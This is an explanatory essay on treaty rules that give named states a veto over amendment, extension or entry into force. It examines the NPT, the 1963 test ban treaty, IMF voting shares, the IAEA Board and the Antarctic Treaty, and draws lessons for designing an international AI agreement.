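# Treaty rules that require named states' consent to amendment or extension, and their use in an AI agreement

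## How treaties are changed and continued, and where a named state's consent comes in

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Treaties meant to last usually contain rules for amending, extending and leaving them, and some of these rules give certain states more power than others. Under the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China can each block an amendment, even if every other party wants it. But these five states had no special say in how long to extend the treaty after its first twenty-five years. That decision required a majority of all the parties, who made the treaty permanent in May 1995.

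A designated party is a state whose consent a treaty requires for a particular decision, whatever the other members want, so it can veto that decision on its own. A state can be a designated party for some decisions under a treaty and not others. For example, the five nuclear-weapon states are designated parties for amending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they had no veto over its extension in 1995. Anyone drafting an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) must likewise decide whether the states that host the most advanced AI development, currently the United States and China, should hold a veto, and over which decisions.

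### Four decisions, and the law when a treaty is silent

People who speak of a state's veto over a treaty often confuse four decisions. Entry into force makes a signed text legally binding. Amendment changes the text. Extension keeps a treaty, a mandate or a rule in force beyond its set end date. Withdrawal ends one state's participation and normally leaves the treaty in force for the others.

Where a treaty has no rule of its own on these matters, the default rules are those of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 agreement on how states make, change and end treaties. It now has 119 parties.

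| Decision | Vienna Convention, if the treaty is silent | NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | All the negotiating states must consent | Needed ratification by the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other signatories |
| Amendment | The parties that agree may amend; the change binds only them | Needs a majority of all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
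| Extension | No separate rule; moving an end date means amending the text | Needed a majority of all parties, after twenty-five years |
| Withdrawal | Possible only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it; twelve months' notice | Open to any party that judges its supreme interests in jeopardy; three months' notice |

The right-hand column lists a different set of privileged states in almost every row. Three governments could each have stopped the treaty from taking effect. Many more than five states can block an amendment, because those with a veto include members of the 35-seat board of the IAEA, the agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites. No single state could have prevented the treaty from continuing.

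By default, Article 39 of the Vienna Convention lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. For treaties with many members, Article 40 requires whoever proposes a change to notify all of them, and gives each the right to take part in the decision and the negotiation. The amending agreement does not bind a party that does not join it.

An amendment can therefore leave two versions of a treaty in force at once. Suppose ten states have agreed on a limit and seven of them later accept a stricter one. The stricter limit applies among the seven, but the original text still governs relations between any of them and the three that refused. A state that joins later is bound by the amended version unless it chooses otherwise, but the original text governs its relations with the three. Article 41 covers a narrower case, in which two or more parties modify the treaty only between themselves. They may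 do so if the treaty provides for it. They may also do so if the treaty does not forbid it, provided that the change does not affect the other parties' rights and duties or defeat the purpose of the treaty as a whole.

Under the default law, a state can't veto a change that the others agree among themselves, but it doesn't have to accept the change either. This works fairly well for treaties whose duties are owed between pairs of states, such as extradition treaties, but badly where each state's restraint depends on everyone else's. If seven states accept a lower limit on a weapon while three rivals keep the higher one, the seven may well regret it. This is probably a large part of why arms control treaties have their own amendment rules.

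Those rules can depart from the default by giving some states a veto, by binding states that voted no, or both. The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963) does both. An amendment takes effect for every party once a majority has ratified it, including the three original parties. Without a veto, those three could be bound by obligations they had rejected. The NPT gives some states a veto, but an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. A nuclear-weapon state could therefore avoid an amendment it disliked by not ratifying it, even without a veto. The veto gives it little extra protection, but does let it stop the other parties from changing the treaty for themselves.

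A veto over amendment also tends to cover its own removal. Both nuclear treaties apply their rule to "any amendment", which includes an amendment to remove the veto. The founding agreement of the Common Fund for Commodities (2026), an intergovernmental fund for commodity development, protects its amendment procedure without privileging any state, since a change to the procedure takes effect only if every member accepts it. The founders' successors will therefore find it hard to remove whatever rule the founders choose.

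### Four ways to designate a party

Drafters have four main ways to pick out the states whose consent they want to require.

- **By name.** The 1963 test ban treaty lists the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union as "Original Parties", and no amendment passes without all three.
- **By a class fixed at a date.** A nuclear-weapon state under the NPT is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.
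- **By a criterion reapplied over time.** The NPT also requires the consent of whichever parties sit on the IAEA's board on the day an amendment circulates.
- **By weight of votes.** An amendment to the founding articles of the International Monetary Fund, the IMF, needs three-fifths of the members with 85% of the votes, a total out of reach without the United States.

The first two methods are more similar than they look. A class with a cut-off date in the past is a list of names in more neutral language, and a state that tested its first device in 1968 or later can never enter it, however large its arsenal. Both methods give certainty, but they also preserve a ranking of states that may go out of date.

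A criterion that is reapplied over time can keep the set of states with a veto up to date, but it leads to arguments about who qualifies and gives states an incentive to qualify just to get the veto. Weighted voting can also adapt if the members actually revise the weights, and a state may then gain or lose a veto without anyone amending a clause that mentions vetoes. The choice of method matters a good deal for AI because a list of leading states drawn up today would have two names on it, and nobody can say with confidence which states should be on it in ten years.

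Designating particular states is one of several ways to give states an unequal say. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) also lists special majorities, permanent seats and separate blocs that must each agree. It is a self-described rough note based partly on conversations with language models, so its details need checking. But it seems plausible that organisations keep their strictest voting rules for money, security and amendments, as the note indicates.

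Forethought also cites the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes on the trade-off in setting the required majority. As the required majority rises, decisions become harder to reach because more states must agree, but the risk of exploitation falls because the majority can override fewer states. If only one state has a veto, that state alone avoids the risk of being outvoted, while decisions become slower for all members.

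### The arithmetic of a blocking share

Under weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, for example in proportion to what each pays in. A proposal passes when the votes in favour reach a required share *q* of the total. Suppose a member with share *w* refuses. The rest can muster at most 1 − *w*, and the proposal fails if that is less than *q*. So a member can block alone whenever

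*w* > 1 − *q*

and a share of that size is a blocking share.

The inequality is strict, so a player whose votes exactly equal the limit has no veto. In *a look at power*, a textbook chapter on voting, three players hold 6, 3 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 8 of the 11, so blocking it takes more than 3. The first player therefore has a veto. The second does not, because the other two can reach 8 without it. But the second and third together hold 5 votes and can block anything the first player wants. The threshold that gives a large member a veto gives the same power to any group of smaller members whose shares add up to enough.

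When an IMF decision requires 85% of the votes, members holding more than 15% can block it. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, reports that the United States holds 16.49% of the votes, Japan 6.14%, China 6.08% and Germany 5.31%. The United States can therefore block such a decision alone, while Japan, China and Germany would have to refuse together to do so.

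The same arithmetic describes vetoes unrelated to money. *Characterization of threshold functions* (2016), a mathematical survey, says a player has a veto if it belongs to every winning coalition. In the United Nations Security Council, a resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members can block it. Ignoring abstentions, this rule is equivalent to a weighted vote in which each permanent member has 7 votes, each of the other ten members has 1, and a resolution needs 39 of the 45. Without one permanent member, the rest can reach only 38. In any single vote, a veto therefore has the same effect whether the rules name the state that holds it or give that state enough votes to block.

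A veto only lets a state block a decision, however, and the usual measures of voting power can mislead about it. Petróczy computed the Banzhaf index for every member of the IMF. The index counts the winning coalitions that would fail if a given member left, then divides that count by the total for all members. The United States scores 23.26% at a voting threshold of 50%, but 2.90% at a threshold of 85%, the same as Japan and China.

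The American veto matters more than this low score suggests. The index treats all combinations of yes and no votes as equally likely, and on that assumption 85% is so hard to reach that almost every winning coalition needs Japan as well. Real proposals usually come to a vote after bargaining, with most members already in favour. A single state holding out can then block the proposal if it has 16% of the votes, but not if it has 6%. The low score does reflect how hard a high threshold makes it for any member, including the veto-holder, to get a proposal passed.

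### The default outcome

The default outcome is what happens if the parties decide nothing, such as when one of them blocks a decision. The treaty or rule then either lapses or continues. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, a study of decision-making in West Germany and the European Community, argued that the effect of unanimity, or of any other voting rule, depends crucially on the default outcome. He credited the point to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and complained that theorists of collective choice had mostly neglected it. Once a common rule exists, failure to agree may leave it in place. Theorists tended to consider only the situation when states first found a system, where failure to agree means there is no common rule and everyone stays free to act alone.

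For example, states A, B and C sign a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Any decision about the treaty's future needs at least two of the three votes, including A's. In the first version of the treaty, the cap lapses after ten years unless the parties vote to extend it. In the second version, the cap continues unless they vote to end it.

| | Lapses without a decision | Continues without a decision |
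|---|---|---|
| A wants the cap to end; B and C want to keep it | Ends: A refuses to extend | Continues: A finds no second vote to end it |
| A wants to keep the cap; B and C want it to end | Ends: A finds no second vote to extend | Continues: A refuses to end it |

A's veto lets it end the cap if the cap lapses by default, and preserve the cap if it continues by default. Each column has the same result in both rows because, when A disagrees with the other two, the default outcome prevails no matter which side prefers it. The choice of default therefore matters at least as much as the choice of veto-holder.

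In the top right-hand case, A cannot end the treaty, but it can leave if the text allows withdrawal. If A is a leading AI state, B and C may see little value in a cap that doesn't include A, so a credible threat to leave can give A some of the leverage of a veto. In the top left-hand case, A may be willing to consent in exchange for something. Asking for a better cap is ordinary bargaining, but demanding something unrelated to the merits of the extension, such as a trade concession, is called hold-up.

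Some treaties leave unclear what happens if the parties do not agree on an extension. In 1995 the parties to the NPT could extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but the text has no rule for a conference that chose neither.

Scharpf's main European case, the Community's agricultural policy, contains both kinds of default. Governments had agreed to keep food prices high, and the policy continued unless all of them agreed to change it. Its cost rose from almost 12 billion European currency units in 1980 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Britain and West Germany, the large net contributors, could not cut the policy back by refusing consent, because without agreement it simply continued. Then the Community ran short of money and needed a larger share of member states' value-added tax, which also required unanimity. The contributors could now block the new money by refusing consent, which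 gave them leverage, and in the spring of 1984 the governments agreed on production quotas for milk. The quotas were fairly permissive, and the incentives to overproduce remained.

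## The nuclear test ban and non-proliferation treaties

The three governments that wrote the 1963 test ban treaty kept a veto over any change to it. In January 1991 two of them, the United States and Britain, relied on that veto to stop a change that most of the parties present favoured.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but leaves underground tests legal because the negotiators could not agree on inspections. According to the UN Secretariat's background paper *Developments Since the Fourth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (1994), they disagreed mainly over whether foreign inspectors could make three visits to a nuclear power's territory or seven. They therefore banned only the tests that each government could detect with its own instruments. In the preamble, the three governments declared that they were still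 seeking a permanent end to all test explosions, and for the next three decades other states pressed them to honor that declaration.

### How a third of the parties forced a conference

Any party may propose an amendment to the test ban treaty. The proposal goes to the depositary governments, which keep the official text and are also the three original parties, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (now Russia). Under Article II(1), as reproduced by the National Archives of the United States, they must circulate the proposal to all parties and convene a conference if one third of the parties request it. To take effect, the amendment must be approved and then ratified by a majority of all the parties, including all three original parties. A minority can therefore force a debate that the original parties would rather avoid, but any one of those three can block the amendment.

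Parliamentarians for Global Action, an association of legislators from many countries, saw that the one-third rule offered a way to seek a complete test ban without persuading the nuclear powers to start a new negotiation. The parties could amend the partial ban to prohibit underground tests as well. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban talks published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes how the association persuaded Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia to table the proposal in August 1988. The association then spent months collecting signatures from other governments. Faille (1989) reports that Tanzania and Papua New Guinea took the count past one third in March 1989, when about forty countries had signed. Although the United States and Britain did not want an amendment conference, they then had a legal duty to help convene one.

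The Soviet Union backed the request, according to the Canadian group Science for Peace, and the other two original parties opposed it. Secretary of State James Baker wrote in a March 1990 letter, held in an Alaska Legislature committee file, that the United States was "firmly opposed" to converting the treaty by amendment.

### The conference of January 1991

The conference met at UN headquarters in New York from 7 to 18 January 1991, and Ali Alatas, Indonesia's foreign minister, presided. By the UN Secretariat's count, 100 of the treaty's 117 parties took part. They considered a new article that would ban all nuclear tests, along with two protocols, one of them on verification. Mexico also proposed sanctions against violators.

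Most of the states present favoured the amendment as the quickest way to end testing. Its opponents argued mainly that verification was too complicated to settle by amending a short treaty. They wanted the subject to go to the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating body in Geneva. That body decides by consensus, so the move would have protected the United States and Britain as well as their veto did, while giving every other member the same power to block.

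The United States and Britain made clear beforehand that they would block any amendment covering underground tests, so the amendment never came to a vote. Nine states (listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, as Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Tanzania, Venezuela and Yugoslavia) instead proposed a more modest decision, under which Alatas would continue consultations and resume the conference at an appropriate time. Seventy-four states voted for it, the United States and Britain voted against, and nineteen, mostly Western, abstained. The decision passed because it was procedural, and the veto in Article II covers only amendments.

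Seventy-four is more than half of 117, so if the same states had voted for the amendment itself, they would have met the majority requirement with fifteen votes to spare. The amendment would then have lacked only the required consent of the original parties. This is about as close to a clean test of the veto's effect as treaty practice offers. It does not prove that the veto alone defeated the amendment, because some of those states might have been more cautious about a binding ban than about further talks.

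Blocking the amendment caused both governments only minor difficulties. Stevens, Scott and Chernos (1991), in *Newsworthy*, report that the United States refused to attend or pay for any further sessions. British ministers had to defend the vote in Parliament, and in a House of Lords debate in June 1991 they argued that Geneva was the better forum (Hansard, 1991). Lord Mayhew suggested that the government would do better to admit that it wanted to test warheads for its new Trident missiles. Lord Kennet pointed out that the New York vote had been about whether to pursue a ban, not where. The minister agreed and said he could not see the point of the question. In November the government again said that Geneva was the better forum, in almost the same words (Hansard, *Partial Test Ban Treaty*, 1991). Lord Mayhew was probably right about the motive, since Britain had at least three more tests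 planned for the Trident warhead, according to UNIDIR.

### Testing stopped anyway

In December 1991 the UN General Assembly backed the amendment process by 110 votes to 2, with 35 abstentions, according to the voting record for the United Nations' *Amendment of the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1991). Alatas kept consulting and held an informal meeting of the parties in August 1993. But the amendment conference achieved nothing further, and the decisive moves came from outside it.

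The Soviet Union suspended its nuclear tests in October 1991, after a mass movement in Kazakhstan opposed the test site there. France followed in April 1992, shortly after its Green Party did well in regional elections. In the United States, Congress attached a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill that contained money for several states President George H.W. Bush needed in the coming election. He called the provision "highly objectionable" but signed the bill. Britain tested in Nevada, so it had to stop too, even though a device was already in its shaft. According to the Secretariat's figures, the number of nuclear explosions worldwide fell from eighteen in 1990 to fourteen in 1991, eight in 1992 and one in 1993.

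The veto therefore protected the American and British governments from the other parties, but not from their own legislatures and voters. UNIDIR credits the 1991 conference with some influence on these events, because the possibility of reconvening it gave Alatas and the non-aligned states a way to apply pressure. The extent of that influence is hard to judge. The Gulf War began while the delegates were meeting, and the press paid them little attention.

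Without the veto, a majority could have bound the United States to a complete ban against its will. The administration firmly opposed a complete ban and might well have withdrawn from the treaty, which would also have freed the United States from the ban on atmospheric tests. The veto may therefore have kept the partial ban intact when most members wanted a complete ban that two of the most important members would not accept.

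In August 1993 the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate a new treaty, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. By then Russia had become less supportive of the older partial ban. In December 1995 it was one of four states, with Britain, the United States and Israel, that voted against another General Assembly resolution on that treaty (United Nations 1995). The new treaty also requires the consent of named states, since it cannot enter into force until every state listed in its Annex 2 has ratified it. This rule gave a veto over the treaty's entry into force to many more states than the three that could veto amendments to the 1963 treaty once it was in force. Five years after the new treaty opened for signature, it had 87 ratifications but still lacked those of thirteen listed states, according to the United Nations' *States Parties Stress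 Determination to Promote Early Entry into Force*.

### Who can block an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took over the 1963 procedure and added a second group of states to it. Article VIII, in the text that the International Peace Institute reprints, works like this:

1. A party proposes an amendment, and the depositary governments circulate it. The date of circulation matters later.
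2. If at least one third of the parties ask, the depositaries convene a conference.
3. The amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties. The majority must include every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, and every other party that sat on the Board of Governors of the IAEA on the date of circulation.
4. A majority of all the parties must then ratify it, and this majority must include the same states.
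5. The amendment takes effect for the states that have ratified it, and for any other party once it ratifies.

The ordinary majority is already hard to reach because it is a majority of all the parties, not just those present. Staying away therefore has the same effect as voting against. With roughly 190 parties, about 96 governments have to vote in favour and about 96 have to complete their domestic procedures.

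Between 30 and 35 states can each block an amendment alone, which is more than one party in six. The Board has 35 seats, and the five nuclear-weapon states normally hold five of them, so the two groups together contain about 35 states. The number is slightly lower when a state outside the treaty, such as India or Pakistan, has a seat, because Article VIII requires only the consent of parties. A state with this power can block an amendment by not voting for it at the conference or by not ratifying it afterwards. Not ratifying is easier because it requires no public vote or explanation. A government may vote yes in good faith and then find that its parliament will not agree, or it may never ask parliament at all.

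The two groups rest on different ideas about who deserves a veto.

| | Nuclear-weapon states | Parties on the IAEA Board |
|---|---|---|
| How a state qualifies | It exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 | The outgoing Board appoints it, or the IAEA's General Conference elects it |
| Number | 5 | Up to 35, normally including the five |
| Can membership change? | Only by amending the treaty | Every year |
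| Which members count | All that have joined the treaty | Those in office when the amendment circulates |

The 1967 date excludes four of today's nine nuclear-armed states from the first group, and each of the group's five members could veto a later date. The group did change once in practice: only three nuclear-weapon states had a veto for the treaty's first 22 years, until China and France gained vetoes by joining in 1992.

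The second group changes often, because elected members serve for two years and cannot immediately stand again for the same kind of seat. But the list for each amendment is fixed on the date the amendment is circulated. A state that left the Board a month later would keep its veto for as long as ratification took, perhaps decades, while the state that replaced it would have none. A proposer might therefore wait for a year in which a government likely to object was off the Board, although most of the technically advanced members are always on it.

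### How the Board chooses its members

The IAEA's founding statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), uses both technical merit and geography to determine who sits on the agency's Board. Each year the outgoing Board appoints the ten members that it considers furthest ahead in nuclear technology, a test that also counts output of raw materials such as uranium. If any of the statute's eight world areas has no member among the ten, the Board adds that area's most advanced member, which currently brings the number of appointed seats to thirteen. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, elects the other 22 under regional quotas.

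This arrangement has had critics since before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board based on the agency's archives, quotes Israel's complaint during the drafting that no major international organisation used "so tortuous a method" to choose its governing body. Denmark feared a new division of countries into unequal groups. India, which had a good claim to a seat, warned that a few industrial states would dominate the Board.

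Someone also has to decide which states meet a test of technical leadership. In 1988 a working group tried six ways of allocating seats, including by population, nuclear power development, research capability and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s an expert group found fair support for a list of indicators but could not agree on how to weight them. The Board therefore still judges who is most advanced, so its current members choose whether to reappoint themselves. Iran has called the result a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

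In October 1999 the IAEA's General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board to 43 seats, eighteen appointed and twenty-five elected. It has still not taken effect, because two thirds of the IAEA's members must accept it. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) counted 68 acceptances in June 2025, when 120 were required. The requirement has risen from 96 in 2007 because new members have joined. Between 2017 and 2025 the number of acceptances rose from 60 to 68, about one a year. At that rate, the remaining 52 would take about 50 years, even if no new members joined.

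No state can veto this amendment, so the delay must have another cause. Part of it looks like neglect. The United States has defended the 1999 resolution as the right way to change the Board, but it is not on the list of states that have accepted the amendment. Russia and China are not on the list either, though Britain and France accepted in 2001.

The rest of the explanation is a second condition. Before the amendment can take effect, the Board and the General Conference must each approve, by 90% of those voting, a list that places every member in one of the eight areas. Four members can block the list in the Board if all 35 vote, and nineteen can block it in the General Conference if all of the IAEA's roughly 180 members vote. Mayhew traces the condition to the Arab states, which were unwilling to see Israel placed in the Middle East and South Asia area before a peace settlement. No list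 has appeared in more than a quarter of a century. Some diplomats told Mayhew that even the existence of a draft would be too sensitive to discuss, while others said that there were several drafts.

Such a group can change. Amendments enlarged the Board in 1963 and 1973, and a narrow one that made room for China won approval in 1984 and took effect in 1990. But the agency was smaller then, and those changes did not depend on agreeing which regional group Israel belongs to. Writing another organisation's governing body into a treaty rule also makes the treaty subject to that organisation's disputes. If the 1999 amendment ever takes effect, then without any change to the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, up to eight more states will be able to block amendments to it.

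### Why extension had no veto

Article X(2) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the 1995 decision on extending the treaty to "a majority of the Parties" and gave no special vote to the nuclear-weapon states or the members of the IAEA Board.

The United States and the Soviet Union probably did not leave a veto out of the extension decision by oversight, since they controlled the drafting by submitting identical texts to the negotiating committee in Geneva and wrote a veto over amendments into Article VIII. According to UNIDIR, the time limit came from several of the other negotiators, who doubted that the treaty would work and insisted on a review every five years and a fresh decision after twenty-five. They were about to give up nuclear weapons permanently in return for a rather vague promise of disarmament. They wanted a later chance to judge whether the nuclear powers had kept that promise,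 and a decision that each of those powers could veto would have suited this purpose badly.

The nuclear powers also had little use for a veto over the treaty's extension. They wanted the treaty to last, and a veto can only prevent a decision. They could have used one to reject a short extension, but that would have left the conference without a decision, and the treaty has no rule for that case. Governments disagreed about what would happen then, so nobody who valued the treaty would have wanted to risk it. Graham, an American arms control official, wrote in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* that some Third World countries asserted that the treaty would expire automatically in 1995. He argued from the treaty's text and negotiating history that it would not.

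### The bargain of 1995

The states that wanted a permanent treaty needed the votes of more than half the parties, and they began well short of that. Selezneva (2025) notes that the states without nuclear weapons, most of them members of the Non-Aligned Movement of developing countries, at first opposed indefinite extension. Many were disappointed by the lack of progress on disarmament and had high hopes of a complete test ban.

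The approaching deadline affected decisions in Washington well before the conference. In May 1993 senior officials debated whether to resume nuclear testing, and Graham argued that new tests were unnecessary and should not put the extension at risk. He recalled being the only one to say so at the first meeting. In July President Bill Clinton prolonged the moratorium. Other influences on his decision included the energy secretary's finding that the arsenal did not need more tests and a poll in which 72% of Americans wanted the moratorium to continue. At the United Nations, some states insisted that the moratoria and the extension of the treaty were not linked, which suggests that others were linking them.

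The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group that followed the talks, lists several more concessions from the fortnight before the conference opened on 17 April 1995. Britain announced that it would withdraw its free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998. Two days later, Britain and France dropped their demand that a future test ban exempt safety tests.

According to the Acronym Institute's summary of the opening debate, representatives of 116 parties spoke, and many non-aligned states repeated requests they had made since the treaty began, starting with a complete test ban. By the 5 May deadline, the conference had three rival proposals on extension, according to the United Nations verbatim record (1995). Canada sponsored the proposal for indefinite extension and went from delegation to delegation collecting signatures. By the third week it had at least 90 signatures, from more than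 half of the parties.

The supporters could have called a vote at that point and won, but they held back. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* explains that the parties wanted consensus on such an important decision if possible. A permanent norm that depends on states restraining themselves would have started badly with seventy or eighty governments on record against it. The parties had also failed to agree on how to conduct a vote.

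Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided, found a way round both problems. According to the Acronym Institute, he asked the conference to agree by consensus that a majority for permanent extension existed. A state that disliked permanent extension could accept that fact without endorsing the extension. The extension decision therefore says that the treaty shall continue indefinitely "as a majority exists" among the parties for that outcome. The conference adopted the decision without a vote, and governments have disagreed ever since about whether this amounted to consensus on the extension itself.

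The opponents got two other decisions in return, which the conference adopted before the extension. One strengthened the five-yearly reviews. The other set out principles and objectives for disarmament, including a complete test ban by 1996. The package also included a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Many non-nuclear states took the order of adoption to mean that the extension was conditional on the other two decisions, but the nuclear-weapon states disputed this.

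The non-nuclear states had leverage in 1995 mainly because the treaty had an expiry date. The five nuclear powers needed a majority to make the treaty permanent, so they would have had to bargain for votes even if they had held a veto over extension. Because they had no veto, none of them could demand concessions by holding up a renewal that the others wanted.

The non-nuclear states could use this leverage only once. Article X let a majority decide how long to extend the treaty. Since that decision in May 1995, the treaty has continued by default, and restoring a time limit would require an amendment under Article VIII, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block. In exchange for the extension, the majority received promises, the most concrete of which was the test ban treaty, but no comparable means of enforcing them.

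### No amendments, and a failed review in 2026

The parties have not amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty since it entered into force in 1970, and they have found it increasingly hard to agree on other matters. In May 2026 the eleventh review conference ended after four weeks without an agreed text. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026) reports that this was the third failure in a row, after Russia blocked the text in 2022 and the United States, among others, did so in 2015.

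Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese president of the conference, produced four drafts, each weaker than the last. Later drafts dropped the references to North Korea and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty that limited their arsenals until it expired in February 2026. Iran was the hardest subject. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes how the United States insisted throughout that the text mention Iran's failure to comply with its inspection duties, and Iran objected just as firmly. A sentence saying only that Iran must never develop a nuclear weapon was not enough to save the draft, and the president did not put the draft to the conference. The next review is due in 2031.

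The treaty sets no voting rule for reviews, and the parties look for consensus, so Iran could block a declaration as effectively as the United States could. The veto in Article VIII played no part. States that cannot agree on a non-binding declaration seem unlikely to amend the treaty under any procedure. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the veto explains most of the treaty's rigidity.

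The IAEA's record is partly similar. Its statute gives no single state a veto over amendments, but the 1999 amendment has still stalled. Three earlier amendments changing the Board did take effect, though, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty has not been amended in 56 years. The comparison is loose, since states can bargain over board seats more easily than over nuclear weapons.

How much the veto matters also depends on the amendment. An amendment setting a deadline for nuclear disarmament would probably win the votes of most parties but need the consent of the five nuclear-weapon states, which would be the obstacle, much as American and British consent was in 1991. Stricter inspections for states without nuclear weapons would meet resistance from those states instead. Some of them sit on the IAEA Board at any given time, and Article VIII gives each of those members a veto as strong as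 China's or America's. The rule therefore protects a good number of non-nuclear states from the nuclear powers, as well as protecting the nuclear powers from the majority.

Governments know before they draft an amendment that a single state can block it, and few diplomats will spend years on a text under those conditions. Amendments that are never proposed because a veto is expected don't appear in the voting record, so the veto's effect can't be measured from the treaty's history alone. The parties have instead adopted decisions that leave the text unchanged. The stronger review process of 1995 took effect at once, without ratification or any of the thirty-odd consents an amendment requires. But such decisions don't bind as an amendment would, and the parties still dispute what the 1995 decisions committed them to.

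## The Antarctic Treaty and its environmental protocol

The Antarctic Treaty gives states that do research in Antarctica a veto over amendments. Of its 58 parties, 29 can each block an amendment, and the other 29 cannot vote on amendments at ordinary meetings. A state can still join the group with a veto if it does enough research and every existing member agrees, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty's class of nuclear-weapon states closed in 1967.

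Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington in December 1959, and it took effect in June 1961. It reserves the area south of 60° south for peaceful purposes and forbids military bases and nuclear explosions there. It also sets aside territorial disputes, since no party gives up a claim or has to recognise anyone else's, and nobody can make a new one. The treaty has no end date, so its members never have to decide whether to extend it, and their disputes concern who may vote and what they can agree to add.

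### Two tiers of membership

Under Article IX, as printed in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), some of the parties meet regularly to make decisions. The twelve original signatories have a permanent right to take part, whether or not they do any research. They are Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Chile, France, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Africa, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom and the United States. A state that joins later has the right only "during such time as" it demonstrates its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there". The article gives setting up a station and sending an expedition as examples of such activity, but sets no threshold. States with the right to take part are called consultative parties, and a measure takes effect only when all of them have approved it.

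Under this wording, a later member could lose its vote by giving up research, while an original signatory could not. But the treaty has no procedure for determining that a state no longer qualifies. Since the consultative parties decide by consensus, that state could presumably block the decision.

Poland was the first to seek a vote under the rule, in 1977. *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process* (Shibata, 2024) recounts that Britain thought the existing consultative parties were admitting a new member, which suggests that they could choose. The United States thought they were only acknowledging that Poland had met the test and so was entitled to its vote. The American view prevailed, but all the consultative parties still had to agree that the applicant had met the test. In practice this gives each of them a veto over new members, much as the British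 view would have done.

According to Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, a state applying for consultative status must now do substantial research in Antarctica, be bound by the treaty's 1991 environmental protocol, and be accepted by every consultative party. In judging the research, governments also consider things the treaty doesn't mention, such as whether the applicant has a stable national programme, its own logistics and publications that others can read. Seventeen states have gained consultative status through this procedure.

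Each admission also adds another state that can block any of the group's decisions. The number of states with a veto has risen from 12 to 29, so existing members have some reason to be selective even about a well-qualified applicant.

### The applications of Canada and Belarus

Belarus applied for consultative status in 2019 and Canada in 2021. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Final Report of the Forty-fifth Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2023) shows that their cases had nearly opposite strengths. Belarus had sent 15 seasonal expeditions and built a station, but its scientists had published only several books and dozens of articles. Canadian researchers had written about 1,500 articles on Antarctica and the Southern Ocean, but they worked largely through other countries' expeditions, and Canada has no Antarctic station. Belarus has the easier case if stations and expeditions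 are what count, as the examples in Article IX suggest.

Neither Canada nor Belarus has been admitted. In 2022 Russia and China questioned whether Canada's research was substantial enough. At the 2023 meeting in Helsinki, some governments said Belarus had not met the research requirement. Canada understood that nobody's position had changed and asked to postpone its application for a year.

Both applications failed again in 2024 in Kochi, India, where the members also had to agree on how to record the reasons. According to Shibata, the final report noted that Canada had reported few scientific and operational activities. It recorded doubts about the quality and diversity of Belarus's research, and added that many parties did not think agreement on its application was possible "under current political circumstances". Belarus had supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine is a consultative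 party with a veto. Ferrada considers this the first time the official record showed the geopolitical context.

The 2025 meeting in Milan reached no consensus on Canada or Belarus, according to the *Host Country Communique* (2025) from Italy's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Daily Maverick (2025), a South African news outlet, called the dispute a recurring tug of war, with China and Russia blocking Canada while Ukraine and several Western states blocked Belarus.

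Klaus Dodds, an Antarctic specialist at Royal Holloway, University of London, told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that Russia was blocking Canada because it wanted Belarus admitted too. If so, this is hold-up, since the quality of Canada's research has nothing to do with Belarus. But this is Dodds's interpretation of Russia's motives. Russia's stated objection, that Canada lacks dedicated infrastructure and a fully developed national programme, does concern the merits. Under consensus, hold-up is hard to distinguish from an objection on the merits, because a state doesn't have to show that its stated reason is the real one.

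Türkiye joined the applicants at the most recent meeting, in Hiroshima in May 2026. Japan, the host, urged the members to judge each application separately. Ukraine supported Canada and Türkiye and wanted to postpone the decision on Belarus, according to the Odessa Journal. None of the three succeeded, and a procedural problem delayed a fourth request, from Colombia. The members expect to consider the applications again in Incheon, South Korea, in May 2027 (the dates are in the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). By then, Belarus will have waited eight years and Canada six.

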